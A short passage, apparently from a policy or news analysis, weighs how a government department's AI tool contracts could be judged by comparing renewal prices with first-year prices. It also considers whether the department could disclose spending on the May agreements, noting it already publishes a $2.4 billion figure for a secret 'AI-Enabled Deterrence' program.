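Officials would have a strong case if renewal prices stayed close to first-year prices once staff relied on the tools. A sharp rise at the first renewal would support the skeptics, particularly if the department kept paying because switching would cost even more. The department could publish a figure for the May agreements even though some prices may be commercially sensitive and the details of classified work must stay secret. It already publishes a figure of $2.4 billion for its secret "AI-Enabled Deterrence" program while withholding the details.
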